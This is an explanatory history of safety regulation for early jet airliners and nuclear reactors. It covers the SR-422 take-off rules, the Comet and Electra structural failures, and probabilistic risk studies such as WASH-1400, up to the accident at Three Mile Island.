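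A small loss of thrust can greatly reduce a jet's climb gradient. Suppose a four-engine jet weighing 240,000 pounds has lost an engine. The other three produce 28,000 pounds of thrust, and overcoming drag takes 22,000. That leaves 6,000 pounds for climbing, so the gradient is 6,000 ÷ 240,000, or 2.5 percent. If a hot day cuts the thrust by a tenth, only 3,200 pounds are left and the gradient falls to 1.3 percent. To raise it to 1.8 percent, the airline would have to leave behind about 10,000 pounds of fuel, passengers or cargo.

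The Board lowered the minimum climb requirements because aircraft now had to meet them on hot days too. It continued to base landing distances on standard temperature because nobody had found a satisfactory way to calculate the effect of temperature on them. Instead, it relied on a large margin, requiring that a jet be able to stop within 60 percent of the runway at its destination.

SR-422 also assumed that an engine would fail at the worst moment of take-off. The manufacturer chose a speed called V₁ and assumed that the critical engine, the one whose loss did the most harm, stopped at that speed. The pilot brakes if an engine fails before V₁ and continues the take-off if it fails later. A failure at V₁ needs the most runway whether the pilot stops or continues, because a pilot who stops has to brake from the highest speed, and one who continues has the most accelerating left to do on the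 remaining engines. The manufacturer calculated both distances, and the airline needed enough runway for the longer one.

A four-engine jet with that engine still dead and its wheels up had to be able to climb at 3.0 percent, and a twin at 2.5 percent. From 400 feet the minimums were 1.8 and 1.4 percent, or about 95 and 74 feet per mile. At the four-engine minimum, a jet would take more than six miles to climb from 400 feet to 1,000. The Board's only defense of the stricter figure for four engines was that it was long-standing practice. One possible reason is that an aircraft with four engines is about twice as likely as a twin to lose one.

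To be conservative, the rule also let manufacturers count on only half of any headwind and made them allow for one and a half times any tailwind. The flight path had to clear obstacles by 35 feet plus 1 foot for every 100 feet travelled beyond the runway, or about 88 feet after one mile and 300 after five. The government had to find that crews of average skill could carry out the manufacturer's procedures consistently.

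These criteria were deterministic, like the AEC's, and in one respect stricter than its single-failure criterion. SR-422 required any four-engine jet that flew more than 90 minutes from a suitable airport to be able to reach one after two engines failed at once.

### Allowing for what the rules had missed

Under Part 4b, the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics, who issued type certificates, could impose special conditions on a particular design. These extra requirements were meant to prevent an unsafe feature or to give the same level of safety as the general rules. The Civil Aeronautics Administration listed the 707's special conditions in a letter to Boeing in October 1957, less than eleven months before it approved the aircraft. Britain's Air Registration Board applied 17 special conditions to American jets, according to *Flight* magazine articles reproduced in an online forum thread, *It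 had nothing to do with the British ARB*.

A manufacturer normally had to meet only the rules in force on the day it applied, so that the requirements would not change halfway through a design. Boeing had applied for the 707 in July 1955, and by 1957 many other applications were pending. If the Board had followed this practice, most of the first jets would have been exempt from the new rules. SR-422 therefore covered every turbine-powered transport that did not yet have a certificate, and it let the Administrator apply other recent amendments where he thought safety required them.

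The Board also kept SR-422 outside the permanent regulations. It said it would consider moving the rules into Part 4b only after practical use had "reasonably verified" them. The move took several years. The Federal Aviation Agency's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1963) records a December 1962 amendment for three-engine aircraft. The performance rules joined the permanent code, by then called Part 25, in 1965.

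The Board had prepared its jet rules through annual reviews with industry. The National Academies' *Type Certification and Rule Making*, from a 1980 study of aircraft safety, praises these reviews for producing the rules in time and urges the government to revive them. The praise slightly overstates how timely the rules were, since Boeing had been working towards a certificate for two years before SR-422 appeared, but the Board did write them before any American airline had carried a jet passenger. The same study found that by 1980 the FAA was instead writing rules mainly in reaction to accidents and to new technology from manufacturers.

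### Two revisions in two years

The Board replaced SR-422 with SR-422A in July 1958, and the Federal Aviation Agency issued SR-422B a year later.

| Requirement | SR-422 (1957) | SR-422A (1958) | SR-422B (1959) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb from 400 feet with one engine out, four-engine aircraft | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| The same climb, two-engine aircraft | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Climb after an abandoned landing, all engines running | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
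| Minimum height at the end of the take-off path | 1,000 feet | 1,500 feet | 1,500 feet |
| Take-off distance | Distance with one engine out | The longer of that distance and 115% of the distance with all engines | As in 1958 |

The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1958) added the 115 percent rule to give ordinary take-offs their own margin. Suppose a jet needs 8,000 feet to reach a height of 35 feet with all engines working, and 8,800 feet if one fails. The 1957 rule required 8,800 feet, but the 1958 rule required 9,200 feet, which is 115 percent of 8,000.

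The Board also changed the speed at which a jet could leave the ground. Under SR-422, pilots had to accelerate "on or near the ground" to a safe climbing speed, and readers interpreted this in ways that gave markedly different results. Jets accelerate so quickly that they tend to overshoot the intended lift-off speed, so holding them down until they reached the climbing speed would have wasted runway. Under SR-422A, the pilot could raise the nose earlier, but only with a margin above any speed at which the aircraft might suffer a ground stall, where a wing held at too steep an angle makes so much drag that the aircraft cannot take off. This had already happened to two British Comets, in 1952 and 1953.

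Some of the lower climb figures came with new safeguards. When calculating the climb after an abandoned landing, for example, the manufacturer could count only the thrust the engines reached within eight seconds of the pilot opening the throttles. This suited jets, whose engines are slow to respond from idle. The cut from 1.8 to 1.7 percent had a weaker justification. The Board cited the longer take-off path and an unexplained "re-evaluation", at a time when no American airline had yet put a jet into service.

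The Board was firmer about the new take-off requirements. Critics argued strongly that the numbers were too high and should be reduced until more experience was available. The Board refused to reduce any of them until experience showed that they were "in fact overly conservative", so anyone who wanted a smaller margin had to produce the evidence for it.

The Federal Aviation Agency had some evidence to draw on by the time it issued *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (SR-422B) in 1959. Certification tests had shown that tying the nose-raising speed to the stalling speed was unnecessary and could penalise aircraft that handled well. SR-422B instead tied it to the slowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground and safely continue the takeoff. The agency also reduced one of the climb margins for twin-engine aircraft from 1.0 to 0.8 percent, based on a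 statistical analysis.

These changes did not apply to the first 707, which received its type certificate on 18 September 1958, because SR-422A was compulsory only for certificates issued after 30 September. In December 1959 *Flight* reported growing doubt that SR-422 had required enough runway performance from this model. The British board insisted on tests of the version ordered by BOAC, the British airline. Boeing fitted a 707 with a tail bumper with a wooden runner and ran trials at Edwards Air Force Base in California to show that the aircraft could not tip back far enough to stall on the ground.

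### Experience from bombers and a prototype

Boeing had learned much about large jets from bombers. Its B-47, which first flew in 1947, had swept wings with engines hung in pods beneath them, the layout Boeing later used for the 707. The Air Force bought about 2,000 B-47s and lost roughly a tenth of them in crashes over their service life, so large jets had a military accident record before airlines flew them. The first 707 used a civil version of the B-52 bomber's J57 engine.

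Boeing also paid for its own prototype, the 367-80, which first flew in July 1954, more than four years before the 707 was approved. A military tanker, the KC-135, followed in 1956. Boeing and the Air Force could therefore find faults in brakes, controls and engines before any passenger was at risk.

This experience was only a partial guide to the 707. The 707 had a wider cabin than either the prototype or the tanker, and airlines would fly it far more hours a year than the Air Force flew a bomber. The B-47's early record did not fully cover even later B-47s. According to AFGROW, an online resource on aircraft structures, the bomber's gross weight rose from 125,000 pounds in the first production model to 206,700 in a later one. Crews also began to use rocket-assisted take-offs and to throw bombs from a steep pull-up, which put loads on the wings that the designers had not expected.

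Swept wings also made it difficult to handle a jet that had lost engines on one side. In 1959 three 707s had accidents on training flights, two of them fatal. In each case the aircraft rolled violently at low speed, though *Flight* suggested that the causes differed. The American authorities told crews to practise such engine failures only at altitude. The British board withheld approval until Boeing improved the controls. Boeing made the tail fin 35 inches taller, added a small fin underneath and planned more powerful rudder controls for the earliest model. A year of service showed that flying the 707 could take more than average skill, although SR-422 had required procedures that average crews could manage.

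### A less novel hazard than the reactor

Jets were a much less novel hazard than power reactors. Airlines had flown propeller aircraft for decades, and accidents had shown that engines fail, wings stall and pilots run out of runway. Jets changed the speeds and distances involved, but officials already knew of these failures, while reactor reviewers had to imagine a core melting in a power station.

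Engineers could also test the worst case on a real aircraft, whereas the AEC could not test emergency cooling that way on a real reactor. A test pilot could shut down an engine at V₁ and measure the aircraft's climb. SR-422 required real take-offs to check that any flight path pieced together from separate calculations was conservative.

Aviation regulators accepted a structural margin of 1.5, while the reactor siting calculation overstated the dose at least fiftyfold for an intact containment. One reason for the difference was the number of people at risk. The first 707s could carry at most 189 passengers, while a reactor accident might force a city to evacuate. The other reason was weight, since every pound of extra metal reduces the fuel and passengers an airplane can carry.

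Jets most resembled reactors in having faults that testing before service could not reveal. A new jet could pass the 1.5 load test and every flight test in SR-422 and still be prone to metal fatigue.

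## Comet and Electra failures that testing before service missed

De Havilland knew that the Comet's cabin went beyond anyone's experience. The aircraft was designed to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The working pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air, which the engineers called P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual. In the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), Lord Cohen, the judge who led the official inquiry into the Comet accidents, described how the company tested this cabin.

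### Two kinds of test on one cabin

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure (P) without bending permanently, and 2 P without breaking. The usual breaking factor for the rest of an airframe was 1.5. De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½ P, then built two sections of it, one from the front and one from the middle, and tested them to 2 P. The company and Britain's Air Registration Board both believed that a cabin unharmed by 2 P would not fail from fatigue at P.

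The engineers pressurized the front section above P about 30 times, including twice to 2P, and to slightly more than P another 2,000 times. They ran these tests to show that the cabin was a sound pressure vessel and that its windows and doors would hold, not to test for fatigue.

From the middle of 1952, British specialists began to suspect that pressure cabins also needed fatigue tests. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed applying somewhat more than the cabin's normal working pressure 15,000 times. That July, de Havilland took a front fuselage section it had already tested and applied the working pressure about 16,000 times. By September the section had survived some 18,000 cycles in all, and then the skin cracked from fatigue at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample, because no Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights and the company expected each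 to make 10,000 over ten years.

### How overpressure lengthened the test

The load in the Comet's cabin skin had to pass around the windows, so the stress was highest at their corners. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 pounds per square inch there, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough, later estimated 43,000 pounds per square inch at the window's edge. The alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000.

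On these figures, 2 P should have produced 86,000 pounds per square inch at the edge and broken the test section. The section held because the alloy is ductile, so a small area at the corner stretched permanently while the metal around it stayed elastic. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched area, which therefore began every later cycle in compression.

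A simplified calculation shows how much this could help. If stretching held the stress at the corner to 55,000 at 2 P, releasing the pressure would take away the full 86,000 and leave 31,000 of compression. Applying P again would add 43,000, so the tension would peak at 12,000, compared with 43,000 in a new cabin. The stress would still swing by the same amount, but fatigue cracks grow mainly while metal is in tension, so the corner would last much longer.

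Passengers flew in cabins that had never been pressurized above 1⅓ P. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overpressure might lengthen the specimen's life. He had thought 18,000 cycles were enough to allow for this effect.

Cohen's technical advisers said the overpressure at least partly explained the test result. They also noted that the windows of interest were near a stiff bulkhead that real cabins did not have. Fatigue lives vary widely between supposedly identical structures, by at least nine to one at high stress according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report. If the test section was at the strong end of that range, a weak cabin of the same design could fail after 2,000 flights. Testing a single specimen therefore could not have justified a life of 10,000 flights, even without the overpressure.

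### Elba, Naples and the decision between them

A Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed gusts or the pilot's handling in the storm, and Cohen saw no reason to disagree. On 10 January 1954 another Comet, G-ALYP, broke up in fair weather near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard.

The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights, and a committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board listed every possible cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely. It considered fatigue in the wing, where cracks had appeared on a test airframe, but de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The committee ordered many modifications, none of which strengthened the cabin against fatigue.

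Lord Brabazon, the Air Registration Board's chairman, wrote that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, admitted that nobody had found the cause but saw no justification for special restrictions. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. On 8 April a third Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard, and the government withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness.

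### The cabin in the water tank

Both Comets had broken up near the top of their climb, and the modifications made after the Elba crash seemed to have dealt with most explanations other than cabin failure. On 18 April Arnold Hall, the director at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin. His engineers put the airliner G-ALYU in a tank and filled both cabin and tank with water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin and let it out again, while jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. Water barely compresses, so a failure in the tank would be mild, whereas a cabin pressurised with air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

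The Comet G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it was tested in a tank. After the equivalent of 1,830 more there, its skin split from the corner of an escape hatch. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department, thought 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service, because the test left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing.

Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, supported him. They tested another Comet, G-ALYR, under pressure loads alone, and its first dangerous crack appeared after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU's.

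| Cabin | Pressure cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Life de Havilland intended | 10,000 | Ten years of service |
| Front test section, 1953 | About 18,000 | Cracked at a window, after earlier tests at up to 2 P |
| G-ALYR, later tank test | About 6,000 | First crack close to sudden failure, under pressure loads alone |
| G-ALYU, tank test, 1954 | 3,060 | Split from an escape hatch |
| G-ALYP, Elba | 1,290 | Broke up in flight |
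| G-ALYY, Naples | 900 | Broke up in flight, probably for the same reason |

The Comets had stood idle for about ten weeks after Elba. According to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, G-ALYU's cabin had failed by 24 June, less than ten weeks after Hall's decision. A tank test begun straight after Elba might have found the fault before the Naples flight. But that test would have needed the same emergency effort, and nobody then saw a reason to repeat a test that the cabin had apparently passed.

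### What the windows had to do with it

The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with corners rounded to a three-inch radius, although popular accounts blame square windows and FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* also attributes much of the trouble to "squarish" ones. The Elba break-up did not start at a passenger window. The decisive piece of skin, which searchers recovered in August 1954, came from the cabin roof and held two small windows that covered radio aerials. Cohen thought the break had probably begun at a bolt hole near the corner of one of them. Nobody knows where the Naples aircraft failed.

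The window corners were weak places, as is popularly believed. Nine of G-ALYR's passenger windows cracked in the tank, and de Havilland's own test section had failed at a corner. Every crack that Atkinson and colleagues found had started at a rivet hole near a corner, not at the edge of the opening. The stress at the outer row of rivets was only about half that at the edge, but a sharp-edged hole might have tripled it locally. The rivets attached a reinforcing frame, so the reinforcement also introduced weak points.

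### What Cohen blamed

Cohen attributed the Elba accident to fatigue of the pressure cabin. He said only that the same cause was possible for the accident off Naples, where the sea was too deep to salvage the wreck. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced even about Elba. He thought two aircraft were unlikely to fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life. Cohen answered that investigators had eliminated every other explanation and that the wreckage showed fatigue.

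He found nobody negligent. De Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice, he wrote, and could not be faulted for trusting its static tests. He also cleared those who had let the Comets fly again, because no country normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident.

This seems fair as a judgment about blame. But the decision to resume flying depended on the engineers having thought of every possible cause, and they had ruled out cabin fatigue because of a misleading test. That test, in which the cabin lasted 18,000 cycles, did more harm after the Elba crash than before it because it led them to look for the cause elsewhere.

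### Whole cabins in Britain, spare strength in America

The Air Registration Board told the inquiry that it would now want at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. From July 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that had not already undergone strength tests. De Havilland thickened the Comet's skin and redesigned its windows, and the Comet 4 entered service in October 1958.

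The FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) describes the different approach that American regulators took. Until 1956 their rules relied on safe-life design, in which a designer either kept the stress so low that cracks never started or retired each part before the age at which it might fail. The first option was of little use for an airframe, because aluminium alloys generally have no stress that they can bear indefinitely. The second required predicting a part's life correctly, which de Havilland had failed to do.

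In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board added a fail-safe option, under which the aircraft had to survive the failure of any one main part. Designers provided alternative paths for the load, so they no longer had to know when a part would crack. The rule required no fatigue tests of a whole airframe and set no limit on an aircraft's life. Boeing chose this option for the 707, and most manufacturers followed in the 1960s and 1970s.

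Some engineers had doubts early on. In the early 1970s the British authorities gave the 707 a life limit of 60,000 flying hours, although it had qualified as fail-safe.

### A fail-safe tail that failed

On 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air 707 carrying cargo was about to land at Lusaka, Zambia, when the right half of its tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail) came off. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all six people aboard. It had flown 47,621 hours. *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in the top strip of the tailplane's rear spar, its main beam. The crack had started at a fastener hole and grown for about 7,200 flights.

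Boeing tested the tailplane of the first 707s thoroughly. A crack appeared only after 240,000 simulated flights, and when engineers broke the pin at the top of the spar, the rest of the structure carried the load. Because the later 707-300 had a larger tailplane, Boeing added a third strip halfway down the spar as a reserve. Flight tests then showed that the tailplane twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its upper skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin passed more load into the fasteners along the spar. Nobody realised how much this would shorten the spar's fatigue life. Boeing did not fatigue-test the new design, and neither American nor British rules required it to.

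Boeing had also designed the reserve strip on the assumption that the spar would fail at its end fitting, as in the earlier test, but the crack was further out. After the accident, Boeing tried both cases on a test tailplane. With the end pin removed, the structure withstood 67 percent of a severe gust load without damage. With the top strip cut where Dan-Air's had cracked, the sheet of metal beneath it tore under the load of an ordinary landing approach.

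Wilkinson identified a more general gap in the fail-safe idea. Once the first part has broken, the reserve has a limited life too, so someone has to find the break before the reserve fails. Dan-Air's tailplane probably held for no more than 100 flights after the top strip broke, or less than 400 hours at the aircraft's recent average of just under four hours a flight. The maintenance schedule called for a close internal inspection of the spar on only a quarter of the fleet every 14,000 hours.

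Mechanics also inspected the outside of the tail during more frequent checks. The Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* concluded that these inspections would probably have caught a completely broken strip but not a partial crack. The last such check took place 176 landings before the crash, so the strip was probably still in one piece at the time. When operators inspected the 521 aircraft with the same tailplane, they found cracked spars on 38.

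### Designing for a crack that is already there

American regulators had been discussing alternatives before the accident, and in 1978 they made damage tolerance the normal requirement for new designs. Engineers now had to assume that a crack would occur, calculate how fast it would grow and how much strength the structure would keep, and schedule inspections to catch it in time. They could still use a safe life where inspection was impractical.

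The crack in the Dan-Air 707 took about 3,500 flights to cross the exposed top surface of the spar. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* records that after the crash the agency ordered inspections of the spar every 375 flights. At that interval, inspectors would have had about nine chances to find a similar crack while it was crossing the surface.

The method works less well when cracks grow fast or stay hidden. In the Comet tests, about 90 percent of the time to failure had passed by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long. Many small cracks can join up before inspectors notice any of them. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its upper fuselage in flight after fatigue in a skin joint. In 1998 American rules began to require evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that new designs would not develop such widespread cracking within their planned life. Britain had required fatigue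 tests on whole pressure cabins since 1956.

### The Electra and a wobbling propeller

The Lockheed Electra, a four-engine turboprop airliner, had a fault that pressure-cycle testing could not have revealed, however many cycles were run. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated two Electra crashes. Its *Aircraft Accident Report, Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C* (1961) describes the breakup of an Electra over Texas on 29 September 1959, which killed 34 people. Its *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US* (1961) covers a crash on 17 March 1960, when the right wing failed over Indiana and 63 people died.

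A vibration that engineers call whirl mode caused the Electra failures. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so a gust makes its hub move in a small circle instead of straight back. A stiff engine mount quickly damps this wobble. If the mount is damaged, the wobble can widen and slow until its frequency matches the rate at which the wing naturally flexes. Each wobble then bends the wing a little further, and the wing can break within seconds. *Braniff Airways Flight 542* attributes the vibration to a damaged mount combined with high speed or rough air. Test flights in a sound aircraft would not have produced this combination.

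The evidence was stronger for the Northwest crash than for the earlier Braniff crash. *Braniff Air 542 left wing structural failure, crash, near Buffalo, TX* records that the Board's case for Braniff included damage consistent with vibration and the sound of an overspeeding propeller about 30 seconds before the wing failed. The case also relied partly on the similarity to the Northwest crash.

Three days after the Northwest crash, long before anyone could explain it, the Federal Aviation Agency limited the Electra to 275 knots. Its normal cruising speed was 360 knots, according to *Lockheed Electra wing failure investigation*. Five days later the agency cut the limit to 225 knots and ordered inspections, but it let the airlines keep carrying passengers.

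Letting the Electra keep flying at a lower speed was a gamble, as the Comet's return to service had been, but it had a better technical basis. The British modifications could help only if one of them addressed the real cause. Aerodynamic forces rise with the square of speed, so at a given height, cutting speed from 360 to 225 knots reduces them by about 60 percent, whatever part of the structure is at fault. The agency could not have known that 225 knots was slow enough, but no third Electra broke up in this way.

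More than 250 engineers and technicians worked on the investigation, and Lockheed strengthened the engine mounts and wings. Time magazine reported that Lockheed's pilots put an Electra through 100 hours of take-offs, landings and dives. For the most severe test, they wore parachutes and flew with an engine mount that the engineers had deliberately weakened. The agency then lifted the speed limit for the improved aircraft, nearly a year after imposing it. Lockheed finished modifying the Electras already in service in July 1961.

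## Predicted and observed accident rates

The AEC made numerical estimates about reactor accidents, which were later tested against experience. The officials who approved the first jets did not promise any particular accident rate.

Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared WASH-740 in 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson insurance bill. According to the abstract of the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, Brookhaven's scientists imagined the worst possible accident at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. In this scenario, the core loses its water, the emergency cooling and the containment both fail, and the wind carries half the fission products towards a city. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the results as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property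 damage.

Brookhaven polled experts to estimate how likely this was. Their answers suggested about one chance in a million per reactor-year, though some refused to give a number. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, as Wellock recounts.

### More confidence without more data

In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, expecting newer containments and safety systems to improve the results. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's reactor research, warned that larger reactors might make them worse. The results did get worse, with a new worst case of 45,000 deaths. The AEC's contractors could not produce a believable probability for such an accident, so the agency kept the update unpublished until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it.

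Meanwhile the AEC's own estimate became more optimistic. By 1971 the agency put the chance of a "Class 9" accident, one worse than the plant was designed to withstand, at about one in a hundred million per reactor-year. On that basis it left such accidents out of its environmental impact statements. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the AEC "should tell the world why they think so".

In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, asked what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, such as the loss of a pump. Such disturbances happened about once a year at each plant, and Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have about one such failure a year between them. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds much lower, at less than one in 400 trillion, an estimate that Stephen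 Hanauer of the AEC called "nonsense".

A designer can reach a number like General Electric's by multiplying failure probabilities. If five devices each fail once in 1,000 attempts and any one of them can do the job, the chance that all five fail is one in a thousand trillion. But this assumes that the devices fail independently, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled all the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed twice in four days because the same badly maintained part had stuck in both circuit breakers. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. American reactors had probably made several thousand automatic shutdowns by then, so Epler's figure was somewhat pessimistic, but General Electric's was wrong by a factor of many billions.

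### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British reactor safety expert, objected in 1967 to sorting accidents into credible and incredible ones. Under the maximum credible accident approach, a designer had to guard fully against a barely credible accident but could ignore a slightly less likely one that was far worse. Farmer proposed plotting a whole range of accidents on a graph, with the frequency of each on one axis and the amount of iodine-131 it would release on the other. A design was acceptable if its accidents fell below a limit line he drew across the graph.

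The simplest limit would keep the average release constant. An accident releasing 1,000 curies would be allowed once in 1,000 years and one releasing 10,000 curies once in 10,000 years, since both average one curie a year. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made the line steeper. On such a line, an accident ten times larger might have to be thirty times rarer.

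Farmer's method made the regulator's judgment explicit, because anyone could see how much rarer a large accident had to be than a small one and could argue about the difference. But the method required accident frequencies that nobody had been able to supply.

### How fault trees and event trees work

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to calculate those frequencies. Hanauer, who recruited him, asked privately, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a power reactor. Such an assessment uses the failure rates of parts and people to estimate the frequency and consequences of accidents.

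Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts such as pumps and relays whose failure rates engineers know from experience.

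The study uses a plant's electricity supply as a simple example. The safety systems need alternating current to drive their pumps and direct current to run their controls. Losing either one counts as a loss of power, so if each supply fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of losing power is 0.001 + 0.001, or 0.002.

The rest of this example uses invented numbers. Alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. If the grid fails 2 percent of the time after a pipe break and the diesels fail 5 percent of the time, multiplying gives the 0.001 for alternating current. Suppose also that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that the emergency cooling fails once in 100 times even when it has power. The event tree then has two paths to a melted core:

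- **Break, then no power:** 0.0001 × 0.002 = 0.2 in a million per year.
- **Break, power available, cooling fails:** 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 in a million per year.

The total is 1.2 in a million. Suppose that the grid connection and the diesels share a cable room, and that once in 100 times a single fault there disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing power rises from 0.002 to about 0.012, and the total rises to 2.2 in a million. The shared room nearly doubles the risk, although no individual part has become less reliable.

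Real trees are much larger. A typical fault tree in the study contained about 300 basic failures and about 30,000 combinations of them. The event trees allowed about 130,000 accident sequences, but many made no physical sense. For instance, electric pumps cannot work if the power has failed. After removing these sequences and those too rare to matter, the team had 78 left for pressurized-water reactors.

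This pruning made the team rather too confident. They wrote that a "what if such-and-such were to happen?" question that did not fit a sequence in the event tree "is not a meaningful question and need not be considered further". They exempted external events and sabotage from this rule, and admitted elsewhere that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete.

### What Rasmussen found, and what his reviewers thought of it

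The AEC had expected the study to confirm the one-in-a-million figure. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of that size for a meltdown with serious health effects. The final report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Large pipe breaks, the subject of the emergency cooling hearings, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures did.

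However, Rasmussen's team found that most meltdowns would harm few people or none. They put the chance of an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths, meaning deaths within about a year, at one in 100 million per reactor-year. Their worst case caused 3,300 early deaths, about as many as in WASH-740, and had a probability of about one in a billion. Their estimate of the chance of a core melt was therefore about 50 times higher than the one-in-a-million figure, but their estimate for a disaster on the scale of WASH-740's was about 1,000 times lower than the experts of 1957 had suggested.

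The executive summary caused most of the trouble. In a single table, it gave an American's annual chance of dying in air travel as one in 100,000 and in an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants as one in five billion. The first figure came from a count of 1,778 deaths in 1969, while the second came from a calculation about accidents that had never happened.

After a congressman complained that the study had misled people about its certainty, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds, a factor of five either way, were "greatly understated". They blamed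 poor data, bad statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They also doubted the conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor, disagreed about the direction of the error. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could be too low by a factor of less than four. The contractor defended the study but conceded that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

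In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Newspapers reported that it had disowned the whole study.

### A candle at Browns Ferry and a valve at Three Mile Island

The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had a fire on 22 March 1975, a few months before the final study appeared. A worker was using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam seal. Bartel reports that the fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. It disabled the emergency core cooling of the plant's first reactor. The operators kept the core covered by using pumps meant for other jobs, and no fuel melted.

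The plant had satisfied the single-failure criterion. It had duplicate pumps, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach both sets. Rasmussen's team added to an appendix an estimate of the risk from such a fire. Lewis and colleagues also concluded from the fire that the study overstated that part of the risk because it did not account for operators improvising.

Operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, made an equipment failure worse. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room indicator led the operators to believe that it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators cut them back because the pressurizer gauge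 made the system appear too full. Steam bubbles then began to shake the main pumps, so the operators shut those off as well, and about half the core melted.

The accident involved no large pipe break, and the emergency cooling equipment worked until operators turned it down, a possibility the 1974 rule did not consider. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major risks. But their analysis of the Surry plant in Virginia, which had a reactor from a different manufacturer, did not include operators misreading a gauge and turning off pumps they needed. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC still paid too little attention to small leaks, disturbances and human error in its research and regulation.

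In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island. The operators cut back the emergency water, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and its operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Nobody made sure that the crew at Three Mile Island heard about the incident.

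### What the containment held

At Three Mile Island, roughly 45 percent of the cladding reacted with steam, compared with the 1 percent limit in the 1974 rule. The hydrogen this produced burned inside the containment building about ten hours into the accident, but the building held. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* notes that in 1986 fallout from Chernobyl, some 5,000 miles away, raised radiation at Three Mile Island to three times the level measured there during the plant's own accident.

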